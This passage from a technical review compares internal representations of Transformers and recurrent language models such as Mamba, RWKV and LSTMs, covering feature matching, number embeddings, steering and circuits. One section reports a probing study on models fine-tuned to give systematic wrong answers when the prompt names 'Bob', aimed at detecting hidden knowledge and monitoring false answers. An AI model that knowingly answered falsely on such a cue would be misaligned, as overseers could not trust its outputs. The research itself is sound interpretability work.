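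Matching features tended to occur at the same relative depth. For example, a feature from layer 4 of Pythia usually had its best match near layer 8 of Mamba. This agrees with the neighbour overlap that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found at matching depths.

Wang and colleagues also tested a small RWKV model, which is recurrent like Mamba. Mamba's features matched those of Pythia, a Transformer, more closely than they matched RWKV's. Averaged over both directions of matching, the score was 0.71 for Mamba and Pythia, 0.63 for Mamba and RWKV, and 0.55 for Pythia and RWKV. If recurrence strongly shaped features, Mamba should have been closer to RWKV, but poorer SAEs for RWKV could also explain its low scores.

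Features with a correlation near 1 are mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Such matches are likely between any two language models that share a tokenizer. More abstract features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features with a correlation in that range may respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples, or they may respond to different things.

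Abstract features also scored lower between two Pythia models, so a low score is not evidence of a difference between architectures. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. A feature for refusing harmful requests would presumably be abstract, so the evidence for shared features is weakest for the kind that matters most to safety research.

### The claim that 99.98% of features align

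Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, make a much stronger claim. They compared one middle layer of Mamba-130M with one of Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia, and counted a feature as active on a token if its activation was above zero. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which two features are active, their Jaccard similarity is

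$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Nagaraj and colleagues matched each of Mamba's 12,288 features to the Pythia feature with the highest $J$. They call a match "aligned" if its $J$ is above 0.35, and all but three features met that threshold. They conclude that the two models converge on almost identical features.

The scores do not support this conclusion. They are all between 0.23 and 0.41, whereas identical features would score 1. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.35 after seeing the range of scores, and they acknowledge that they have no chance baseline.

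The chance level depends on how often features are active. If two independent features are active on shares $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, their expected similarity is about

$$J = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If both features are active on 1% of tokens, the score expected by chance is 0.005, so a score of 0.35 would be impressive. If both are active on 55% of tokens, the score expected by chance is 0.3025/0.7975, or about 0.38, which already counts as aligned. Activation rates between 52% and 58% would produce the whole range from 0.35 to 0.41 without any relationship between the models.

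Searching for the best match makes the problem worse. If one Pythia feature is active on nearly every token, its similarity with any Mamba feature is roughly the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. Every Mamba feature active on more than 35% of tokens would then have an "aligned" partner, and it could be the same Pythia feature for all of them.

Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features are active, so chance may or may not explain the result. SAE features are supposed to be rarely active, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the narrow range of scores is suspicious. Both models should have some features for single tokens, and these should match almost perfectly, as they did for Wang and colleagues. However, no pair in Nagaraj and colleagues' comparison scored above 0.41. Features that are weakly active on about half of all tokens would explain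 this well.

A simple check would be to shift one model's activations by a few thousand tokens and repeat the search for the best match. If most features still scored above 0.35, the alignment would be an artefact. Until someone does this, the figure of 99.98% should be treated as very weak evidence.

The same problem affects the few features that Nagaraj and colleagues describe as different. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and parts of foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated things. But their dictionary for Mamba had only 12,288 features, compared with 32,768 for Pythia, and a smaller dictionary could have the same effect. They also note that this is only one pair of features.

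### What shared training data leaves open

Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, so differences in training data cannot explain why only Pythia has a dominant direction, or why probes locate the answer so much better in Pythia. The models' similarities are much harder to interpret. The two may have the same features because of the shared training text, because they use the same tokenizer, or because both predict the next token with a stack of layers that add to a residual stream.

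Separating these causes would require varying the data as well as the architecture. Researchers could train one Pythia model on the Pile and another on a very different collection of text, then match their features in the same way. A score well below the 0.68 that Pythia and Mamba reach would mean that data matters more than this change of architecture. A score of about 0.72, like that of two Pythia models trained on the same text, would mean that the choice of collection matters little. Hoang and colleagues' models differ in their data, but also in size, age and training method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of data.

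Edamadaka and colleagues varied both data and architecture in their study of models of matter, and found that data mattered more on familiar inputs and architecture on unfamiliar ones. The same may be true of language models, in which case the similarity between Pythia and Mamba on ordinary web text might not extend to the strange strings that some attacks use.

### The recurrent state

All of these comparisons use the residual stream or the SAE features derived from it, so they leave out the recurrent state. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026), a small study of Mamba-130M, suggests that the recurrent state's geometry can be very different. Wagh and Singh took the recurrent state after each sentence and averaged it down to one vector. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the cosine similarity between these vectors averaged 0.9999, so they pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

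A classifier trained on the vectors to recognise grammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. It did better than chance with the model's ordinary token outputs. Wagh and Singh conclude that the state's content is not linearly accessible until the layer's learned output step has processed it.

That conclusion seems too strong. The same state vectors gave 79% accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which would be impossible if they were effectively constant. Cosine similarity is high whenever all vectors share a large common part, even if the small remainder differs in useful ways. Averaging the state may also have destroyed information. Yarden and colleagues did not average the state, and they could read information about the target entry from it with linear probes in much larger Mamba-2 models.

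So the recurrent state probably has readable content, but there is little evidence on whether it resembles anything in a Transformer. Its natural counterpart is the KV cache, since both carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A direct test would be to train probes for the same facts about earlier text on Mamba's state and on Pythia's keys and values, then compare which facts each contains as the text gets longer.

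## Number representations in Transformers, linear recurrent networks and LSTMs

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrow topic, how models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 999. It varies the training text and the architecture separately, which the comparison of Pythia and Mamba could not do. The researchers trained a Transformer, an LSTM and two linear recurrent networks (Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet) on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and also trained the Transformer on altered versions of that text. The LSTM had 232 million parameters and the others just under 320 million. All four models developed the same periodic pattern in their number vectors, but in the LSTM the pattern came with almost no arithmetic structure.

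### Spikes and readable remainders

Fu and colleagues examined token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its input tokens before any layer processes them. Their tokenizer has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, which gives 1,000 vectors $e(n)$. The embedding table has the same form in all four models, so architecture can affect its values only through the gradients that come back from the rest of the network during training.

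To find periodic patterns, Fu and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embeddings along the number line:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp(-2\pi i \nu n)$$

Here $N$ is 1,000 and $\nu$ is a frequency. If the embeddings have a component that repeats every ten numbers, the power $\|F_\nu\|^2$ spikes at $\nu = 1/10$, or period 10.

Every pretrained system Fu and colleagues examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These included Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, the hybrid Kimi Linear, and GloVe, a word-embedding method older than the Transformer. The spikes appeared even without a model, when they replaced each embedding with the token's frequency in the training text.

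This is likely because people prefer round numbers. *On Round Numbers* (2010) analyzed Dutch, English, German and French text and found that a number's frequency depends heavily on its size and roundness, and that roundness is related to "10-ness", "2-ness" and "5-ness".

A harder test is whether a linear probe can read the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from its embedding. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

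$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A probe that gets 55% of last digits right has a kappa of 50%, because guessing would get 10% right. Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence and the remainders that a probe can read geometric convergence.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that spikes are necessary for readable remainders but not sufficient. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$. Group the numbers by remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the group with remainder $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all embeddings. If $T$ divides $N$, then

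$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

The spike therefore measures how far apart the groups' averages are. It contains no information about how widely the numbers scatter around those averages.

Their counterexample gives each number a one-dimensional embedding. Write $n = r + mT$, where $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below $n$, and set

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

For the numbers 0 to 7 with $T = 2$, $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.1$, the even numbers are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the odd numbers are at 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A threshold at 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly.

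With $B = 10$, the even numbers move to 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the odd ones to 1, 11, 21 and 31. The two averages are still 1 apart, so $\Phi_2$ is 2 in both cases. But even and odd numbers now alternate along the line, and no single cut classifies more than five of the eight correctly. The advantage over guessing shrinks as the list grows. When 1,000 numbers are arranged this way and classified by last digit, the best possible accuracy is 10.9%, against 10% for guessing.

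Raw token frequencies probably fail for a similar reason. A number's frequency depends strongly on its size, which acts like $m$ in the example and scatters the numbers within each group.

Fu and colleagues also write that without any power at period $T$, no linear probe can beat chance. This half of the theorem needs a small qualification, because equal averages do not guarantee chance accuracy. If three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, but a cut at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, shows that when the groups have equal averages, no linear predictor achieves a lower convex loss than a constant one. Logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues used, minimises such a loss, so it gains nothing from the embeddings in this case.

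### Four architectures on the same text

Fu and colleagues trained the Transformer and the two linear recurrent networks with two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, which are different rules for updating the weights. They trained the LSTM only with AdamW. These are the kappa scores for last digits, in percent:

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
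| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

The first three models are hard to rank. The Transformer leads Mamba-2 by 8.7 points with Muon but trails it by 8.0 with AdamW. Changing the Transformer's optimiser moved its score by 13.3 points, more than either gap. Researchers who used only one optimiser could easily have mistaken the optimiser's effect for an effect of attention.

Results for larger models also do not divide by architecture. In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, probes read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Remainders modulo 3 were harder to read in some models. Kappa was 99.4 for Mamba-2.8B and 48.5 for Falcon-Mamba-7B, which are recurrent, and 99.8 for Llama-3-8B and 73.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, which are Transformers. These models also differ in training data and size, so the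 comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a recurrent memory prevents a model from representing numbers by their remainders.

The scores measure only the information that a linear probe can extract, and the embeddings may contain more. The Transformer trained with Muon had a kappa of 85.4 for last digits, or about 87% accuracy. The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, yet the probe for that remainder had a kappa of only 63.5, or about 71% accuracy. Numbers ending in 3 and 8 have the same remainder modulo 5, but they may lie in separate regions that a linear probe cannot easily assign to one class.

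### The LSTM's failure and its partial repair

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer. To explain its failure, Fu and colleagues looked for the direction with the highest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. This ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM. The LSTM's within-group variance was also 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Fu and colleagues prove that the power at period $T$ determines the best ratio only to within a factor of $T - 1$ times the ratio of widest to narrowest variance, which is about 77,000 for the LSTM at period 10. Remainders can still be readable despite such uneven scatter if the periodic signal lies in a narrow direction, but in the LSTM it evidently did not.

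Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to architecture rather than capacity, since a four-layer LSTM did no better or worse than a twelve-layer one. This is weak evidence because a smaller model could hardly score worse than chance. Even the twelve-layer LSTM had only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with about 185 million or more in each of the other models.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Fu and colleagues gave the twelve-layer LSTM a residual stream by adding residual connections. Kappa rose from about zero to 85 for even and odd numbers and to 39 for last digits, and the unevenness of the scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Residual connections add almost no capacity, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

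The residual stream, which the Transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet all have, was therefore the part of the architecture that mattered most here. Dividing networks into Transformers and recurrent models would group the LSTM with Mamba-2, although Mamba-2's number embeddings are much more like the Transformer's. It is less clear why residual connections help. They give the training signal a direct path back to the embeddings, but shortening the path by removing eight layers did not help.

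The repair also closed only part of the gap. The other three models have more parameters and have normalisation layers, which the LSTM lacks. Either difference could explain the remaining gap. The plain LSTM may also have been a worse language model.

An older type of recurrent network can learn this structure when the task requires it. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a single-layer recurrent network, simpler than an LSTM, to add numbers modulo 113. The network learned the method earlier work had found in a one-layer Transformer. It represents each number $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, and combines two numbers into $\cos(\omega(a+b))$ and $\sin(\omega(a+b))$. Removing any one of its six main frequencies left accuracy above 99%, while removing all six reduced it to chance.

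This network had no residual connections, so periodic features can form without them. Residual connections seem to matter when a deep network learns the structure of numbers from ordinary text, where the training task does not require learning that structure.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues next kept the Transformer architecture and Muon optimizer fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training signal. In one condition, they swapped numbers between documents, which preserved realistic sequences of numbers but separated them from their original surrounding words. In another, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs. They also limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, the model could see together.

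| Training condition | Kappa for last digits (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between contexts | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | about 0 |

The Fourier spikes were nearly identical in every condition, so token frequencies are enough to produce them. Whether remainders can be read from the representations depends on how numbers occur with words and other numbers. For example, "about" comes before 40 more often than before 43, which can lead a model to treat multiples of ten alike.

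Two word-embedding methods learned part of this structure from the same 10 billion tokens. Word2vec had a kappa of 29.3, and PPMI, which uses only a table of how often words occur together, had 27.1. The Transformer reached 45.0 even when it had access to only one number at a time, so it apparently extracts more from the words around a number than these simpler methods do.

Destroying the relevant statistics in the text reduced the Transformer to chance, and the LSTM stayed at chance even on intact text. These results give some support to both views of what networks learn, since the text has to contain the structure and the network has to be able to learn it. But Fu and colleagues altered the text only for the Transformer, so Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet could have reached similar scores from a different mix of clues.

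A Transformer can also learn the structure from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into blocks of three digits. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task requires remainders. The probes became nearly perfect with both optimisers. When every number fitted into one token, the task did not require remainders, and the probes' kappa stayed near chance. The Fourier spectrum in that case varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights.

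### How co-occurrence produces geometry

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how word statistics can produce regular shapes, such as the circle on which language models arrange the months. Word-embedding methods approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a table of the PMI between words, the same measure Huh and colleagues use in their derivation. If each entry depends only on how far apart its two words are around a cycle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves.

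Four seasons are enough to show this. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.6 with the opposite season:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.6 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vectors $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.6, and the other two eigenvalues are 0.4. Using the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as coordinates puts winter at $(1, 0)$, spring at $(0, 1)$, summer at $(-1, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -1)$. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only associations between pairs of words.

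In Wikipedia text, the association between two months depends mainly on the time between them. The predicted circle appeared in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a Transformer. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern for months in another collection of Wikipedia text and in small autoencoders trained on it. Ambiguous words disturb the circle. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), counting "may" only where it appeared to mean the month improved the match between predicted and actual embeddings from 0.90 to 0.96.

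When Karkada and colleagues erased all information about which months occur together, the months' embeddings still formed a circle in calendar order. Their positions can be recovered from other words, because many of these are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August".

Karkada and colleagues suggest that this geometry is largely independent of architecture. But their proofs cover only word embeddings, and the only language models they tested were Transformers. The LSTM of Fu and colleagues is a reason for caution, because it learned from the same co-occurrences as the other models, yet remainders could not be read from its number embeddings. The theory's simplest case also does not explain the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. If the association between numbers only fades smoothly as they get further apart, the slowest waves dominate, so the shorter periods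 must come from something else, such as the preference for round numbers.

### Implications for other claims of convergence

The Platonic representation hypothesis would predict agreement such as shared Fourier spikes, but token counts also produce these spikes. A claim of convergence therefore needs a control that preserves token frequencies and removes all other structure in the text. For the matching features of Pythia and Mamba, one could train both models on text with its words in random order and count how many features still match.

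*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) describes number representations as "almost perfectly universal". Eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings, though how often each token occurs could explain much of that agreement. The stronger evidence is that probes built on sine waves recovered a number's exact value from most layers with more than 90% accuracy. All the models were Transformers, so the word "universal" goes beyond what the paper tested.

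OLMo 2 32B is an exception among Transformers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's embeddings barely showed the wave pattern, although it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A clear wave pattern in the embeddings is apparently not necessary for accurate arithmetic.

A model may also have a readable structure in its representations without using it for a particular calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents months on a circle, but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle.

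Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they moved the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". The sum was present at layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The features that carried the sum had periods 2, 5 and 10, the same periods as the spikes in the embeddings.

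Llama, then, uses its periodic number features in computation. Fu and colleagues' probes can read remainders from Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, but they cannot show whether these models use the remainders in the same way. Testing that would require interventions like these on the recurrent models.

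## Whether circuits, interpretability methods and activations carry over

Since 2024, researchers have probed and intervened on the internals of recurrent models, mostly small ones. Most methods developed for Transformers work on these models with little change. There is less evidence that the two kinds of model share the same circuits. Moving activations between different models has so far required fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond Transformers among the field's open problems.

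### Steering the residual stream and the recurrent state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV. One was contrastive activation addition, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To get a vector for survival instinct, for example, they took questions with two possible answers and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other. The steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations at the answer letter:

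$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}]$$

They then added a multiple of this vector, usually between −3 and 3, while the model answered new questions.

Their best comparison is between Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a Transformer pretrained on the same text, after both were fine-tuned on the same chat data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. In a second comparison, steering affected those two behaviours less in RWKV-5 than in Llama-2-7B-chat, but its effect was more consistent across layers. This is weaker evidence because the two models differ in training as well as architecture.

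Paulo and colleagues applied the same formula to the recurrent state. Steering the state alone changed behaviour in both recurrent models. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects were not additive. This may be because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

The effect of a state vector also persists after a single addition. Paulo and colleagues computed one for RWKV from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". They added it once, just before the model's response, whereas with ordinary steering they added the vector at every token. The model then wrote a story about dogs in French. They report only a handful of examples and no success rate, and editing a Transformer's KV cache once might have a similar effect.

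### Intermediate predictions and hidden knowledge

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. It sends the residual stream from that layer directly to the output step. The tuned lens, the second method that Paulo and colleagues tried, first applies a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

$A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction. The method only requires layers that add to a residual stream, so it should work on Mamba and RWKV.

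In Mamba and RWKV, as in Transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. Its predictions were worse for Mamba than for Pythia or RWKV at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect this is because Mamba uses one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. An early vector is still close to the embedding of the current token, so the lens predicts that token instead of the next one. A Transformer could share its matrices too, so this weakness probably doesn't come from recurrence.

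The third method is meant to find knowledge that a model has but does not express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer binary questions correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". They trained linear probes to predict the correct answer on easy Alice questions, then tested them on hard Bob questions where the two characters' answers differ. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

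A probe based on the difference between two averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69. For a version of logistic regression that compares both answers to each question, the paper's summary lists 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for BTLM. The 0.52 is probably an error, because BTLM's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71.

The probes' performance depended more on the task than on the architecture. The averaging probe scored 0.98 on Mamba and 0.97 on BTLM for judging sentiment, but close to 0.5 on both models for two of the arithmetic tasks. A detector that flags unusual patterns in the probes' outputs did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85). For monitoring a recurrent model for false answers, the main problem is that the probes are unreliable on some tasks in both architectures.

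### Locating and editing facts

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to find where Mamba-2.8B recalls facts, and compared it with Pythia-2.8B. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts "basketball". With "Pelé" in place of the name, it predicts "soccer". They ran the Pelé prompt again but replaced one internal vector with the corresponding vector from the Jordan prompt. The effect of that vector is

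$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of "basketball". If it is 0.80 for Jordan, 0.05 for Pelé and 0.50 after patching, the effect is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6.

Across 400 facts, the effect was large at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in GPT models. The components of the two architectures match less closely. In Transformers, the feed-forward networks matter at the subject's last token but not at the prompt's, while attention matters mainly at the prompt's. Mamba's state-space outputs also matter mainly at the prompt's last token, but no component of Mamba specialises in the subject's last token.

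Sen Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the key $k$ of a subject return a new value $v$, the simplest update is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

This gives $(W+\Delta)k = v$ and leaves the output for any key orthogonal to $k$ unchanged. ROME uses a more careful version to limit side effects. In a Transformer, $W$ belongs to a feed-forward network. Mamba has no such networks, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing three other matrices in each block: the one that feeds the recurrence, the one that feeds the gate, and the output matrix.

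On 2,000 counterfactual statements, all three worked well in a range of early to middle layers. The overall score covers the edited prompt, paraphrases of it and unrelated facts about similar subjects. After about layer 43, edits to the gate and output matrices no longer carried over well to paraphrases. An edit counted as effective if it made the new answer more likely than the old one, a fairly lenient standard.

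The editing method therefore transfers to Mamba, but its success is weak evidence of where Mamba stores facts. Earlier work on Transformers showed that the places patching identifies are not always the best places to edit. The same seems to be true of Mamba, since the same fact can be inserted by editing any of three different matrices.

### The induction circuit

Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If B follows A early in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Transformers do this with two attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer. The first head copies information about A into the vector at B's position. When A appears again, the second head attends to the position with that information and copies B from it.

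Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba-130M, one of the models whose features they had matched. They used path patching, which replaces an activation with one from a prompt with a different B and lets the change affect the output only along a chosen route. Replacing layer 17's recurrent state just before the second A lowered B's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 8 to 10. A drop of 8 makes B about 3,000 times less likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same. The next largest drops, in layers 12 and 20, were about 2.

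Information about the pair A and B entered layer 17's state almost entirely at the token after B. Each Mamba layer has a short convolution before the recurrence, which mixes each token with the three before it. At the token after B, this convolution takes in both A and B. Changing its input from either one lowered B's logit by 8 to 15. So Mamba stores the pair in its state one token late, then uses the second A to retrieve B.

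Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same algorithm, though they acknowledge that the comparison is only qualitative. Agreement at this level of description is not very surprising, because any network that solves the task has to associate A with B and then use the second A to retrieve B. But Mamba joins the two tokens by convolution within a single layer, whereas a Transformer joins them with an attention head in an earlier layer.

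Wang and colleagues do not know why Mamba delays storing the pair A and B. The convolution already covers both at B's position, so Mamba could store the pair immediately.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same delay in a larger model, Mamba-370M, on a different task, in which the model has to find the name that appears only once. A typical prompt is "Friends Ana, Ben and Cleo went to the office. Cleo and Ana gave a necklace to", and the correct answer is "Ben".

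Layer 39 of the model's 48 layers was a bottleneck. In one experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from moving prompt-specific information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy was about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them. However, removing layer 0 completely had a large effect, so it probably mostly processes each token separately.

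The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one token forward before it enters the recurrent state. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift in their smaller model on the same kind of task, so it seems to be typical of Mamba models, at least small ones. Because of this shift, a researcher who examines what enters the state at a name's own position could wrongly conclude that the layer ignores the name.

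Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also control the model's answer by editing the input to layer 39's state. They averaged the input vectors for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model changed its answer to the new name more than 95% of the time, which suggests that the layer represents names linearly. The vectors for the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but those for the repeated names in the second sentence were much less compatible with them. An earlier layer must therefore distinguish first mentions from repeats, as the task requires.

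Layer 39 then writes the result to the last token. Cutting its connections from all other tokens lowered the accuracy of an automatically discovered circuit only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The tools that found this circuit were originally for Transformers, and another round of pruning produced a smaller circuit that reached 88% on new prompts. This is good evidence that circuit-finding methods transfer. Showing that the circuit itself matches the one in GPT-2 would also require matching the steps in the two models and testing them with the same interventions.

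### The flow of information in factual recall

Attention knockout tests whether a model's answer depends on information passing from one token to another. Researchers set the attention weight between the two tokens to zero and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls. Mamba has no attention weights, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found the method difficult to adapt, so they blocked information from one token to all later tokens instead.

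Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, managed to block single pairs. Substituting Mamba's update into itself repeatedly gives

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} \left(C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{i+1} B_i\right) x_i$$

The term in brackets acts as the attention weight from position $t$ to position $i$. Setting it to zero removes the contribution of $x_i$ to $y_t$ without changing the contributions of $x_i$ to other positions.

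Endy and colleagues tested Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and three Transformers (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) on 672 facts, blocking the flow of information between tokens in nine consecutive layers at a time. In every model, the right answer became much less likely when they blocked information from the subject to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle. GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", in early layers, and the other two Transformers showed a similar pattern, but the Mamba models depended on those words in late layers.

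Part of this difference could come from Mamba's one-token delay. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about "Music" may enter the state at "is", which the analysis counts as part of the relation. Blocking the relation would then also block some information about the subject. A simple check would be to repeat the comparison with the first token after the subject counted as part of the subject.

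In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's contribution to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues do not explain this result. Removing information should not normally have this effect, so the knockout may do something other than remove information in those layers, which is a reason for caution about the method.

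Falcon-Mamba has 7 billion parameters, but the two detailed circuits come from models with at most 370 million. The closest evidence for larger models is Yarden and colleagues' work on the gates of Mamba-2. Bick and colleagues found that attention layers take over part of the retrieval in hybrids. A hybrid may therefore not need Mamba's version of the induction circuit, and its attention layers could contain something closer to the Transformer's.

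### Joining a Transformer to a recurrent network

The most direct test of whether activations carry over is to run the first layers of one model and then the later layers of another. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *NinaXander* with an RWKV-4 model and a Pythia model, each with about 7 billion parameters. They left both models' weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small network that translates residual-stream vectors from one model to the other. Each model builds its own recurrent state or KV cache, so only the residual stream passes between them.

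They chose a favourable pair. Both models have 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer, and both learned from the Pile before instruction training. The table shows accuracy on two sets of science questions, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Layers used | ARC-Easy (%) | SciQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| RWKV alone | 61.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 of Pythia, then 27 of RWKV | 62.2 | 69.2 |
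| 17 of Pythia, then 15 of RWKV | 57.5 | 68.0 |
| 5 of RWKV, then 27 of Pythia | 59.6 | 70.9 |
| 17 of RWKV, then 15 of Pythia | 48.6 | 54.5 |

Switching after 17 layers is more informative than switching after five, when the second model still does most of the computation. If Pythia's vectors after layer 17 go directly to Pythia's own output step, accuracy is only about 41% on ARC-Easy and 50% on SciQ, so RWKV's last 15 layers seem to do useful further processing of those vectors. However, this baseline is essentially the logit lens, which underestimates what a middle layer contains. A tuned lens would be a fairer comparison.

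The adapter itself loses information. When Kotama and colleagues translated Pythia's vectors after layer 17 into the adapter's shared space and back into Pythia, accuracy fell to 57.4% and 71.1%. When RWKV supplied the first 17 layers, accuracy was another 9 and 17 points lower. Some of this extra loss may be due to RWKV being the weaker model, so it does not measure how incompatible the two models' vectors are.

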